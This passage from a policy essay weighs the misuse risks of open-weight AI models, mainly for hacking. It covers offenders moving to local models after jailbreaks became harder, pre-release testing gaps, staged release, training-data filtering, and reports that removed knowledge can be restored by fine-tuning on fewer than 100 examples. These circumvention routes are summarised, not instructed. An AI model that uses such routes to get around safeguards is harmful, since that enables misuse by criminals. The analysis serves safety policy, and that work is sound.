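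Most offenders also seem to do well enough without the best models. Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that opportunistic criminals have little reason to look for new flaws while years-old ones still make them money. As of September 2026, Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks that use previously unknown flaws.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos Preview had become public in April. He had argued that GLM-5.3 was about as capable and that little had visibly changed a month after its release. Then a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October. Lambert largely keeps his view but admits he is nervous about it, and he now thinks "fine" may understate the cost of repairing so much software. He also points out that finding a flaw is only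 one stage of an attack. For example, someone who can break into Firefox still has to get victims to visit the right web page.

A quiet month is reasonable evidence against a sudden surge in ordinary attacks, but very weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If open-weight models created a 5% chance of a disaster each year, more than 99% of months would still pass without one.

Critics of open release also doubt that attackers and defenders benefit equally. Papadatos, of SaferAI, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most cybercriminals, but that private AI agents could help them with many tasks at once. A developer who misjudges the balance can't recall the model once it has been released.

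Stricter hosted services may push some offenders towards local models. Forum members discussed offline models more after jailbreaks became harder in late 2024, although many later chose Claude. Suppose a million people misuse models, 35,000 of them locally. If stricter safeguards stopped 200,000 people from misusing hosted services and one in ten of those switched to a local model, the number of local misusers would rise to 55,000, but the total number of misusers would fall by 180,000.

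The stricter safeguards would therefore do more good than harm unless the 20,000 people who moved to local models each caused at least ten times as much damage as the average person the safeguards stopped. That is unlikely for fraud, because a weaker model at home isn't ten times as useful as a hosted one. It is more plausible for rare disasters, since the people who bother to move may include the most skilled and determined, and nobody would be monitoring them any more.

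### Measures that still reach local users

Testing before release is the last chance to stop a dangerous model from spreading. Casper and colleagues recommend that developers test deliberately altered versions of their models, as OpenAI did. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a 2026 review for the American research organization RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues examined how developers tested 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the review's criteria for tests suited to open weights, and most met none. A model that failed the criteria isn't necessarily dangerous, but there is less evidence that it is safe.

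A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security companies tried it. A longer period of hosted use would let a developer see how people misuse a model before releasing its weights, which can't be undone. Özcan and colleagues propose a general rule that developers make a model more open only as evidence of its safety builds up. The European Union's voluntary code of practice encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, because monitoring an open-weight model afterwards is difficult. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework for checking models' hacking abilities doesn't appear to cover open-weight models.

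Filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that stay with a model on a home computer. A model that never learned how to make a weapon can't explain it, even with its safety training removed. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Brien and others in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological dangers. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

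OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar closed model whose datasets had not been reduced. OpenAI may have left in enough material for the model to learn from. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Removing knowledge after training is even less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that people can reverse the removal by fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples.

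Download sites can remove models that people have altered for crime. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was unrealistic to stop general image models from spreading, but that action against versions made specifically for fake nude images was feasible and justified. A site could likewise remove language models whose makers advertise them for fraud and leave general ones alone. As with other removals, this would mostly affect casual users.

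Governments could also require companies that host open-weight models to look for signs of crime, since the Firefox experiment suggests that some currently miss even sustained work on attacks. They could require companies that rent out servers to check the identity of anyone who rents a machine large enough to run GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. Few people can run such models at home, so these checks would cover much of the local use of the most capable models, but they would not affect people who run a 27-billion-parameter model on a gaming computer.

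Defenders can use the capability lag to prepare. Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. On updated computers, GLM-5.3's users could no longer exploit any flaw the organizations had repaired before late August. Uren argues that governments should put more effort into this kind of work and less into keeping dangerous models away from criminals, which he considers impossible.

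Fixes help only if they reach users quickly. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep each fix private until an update is ready, and to shorten the time between the fix and the update. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly, but GLM-5.3's fastest attack took only 12 hours.
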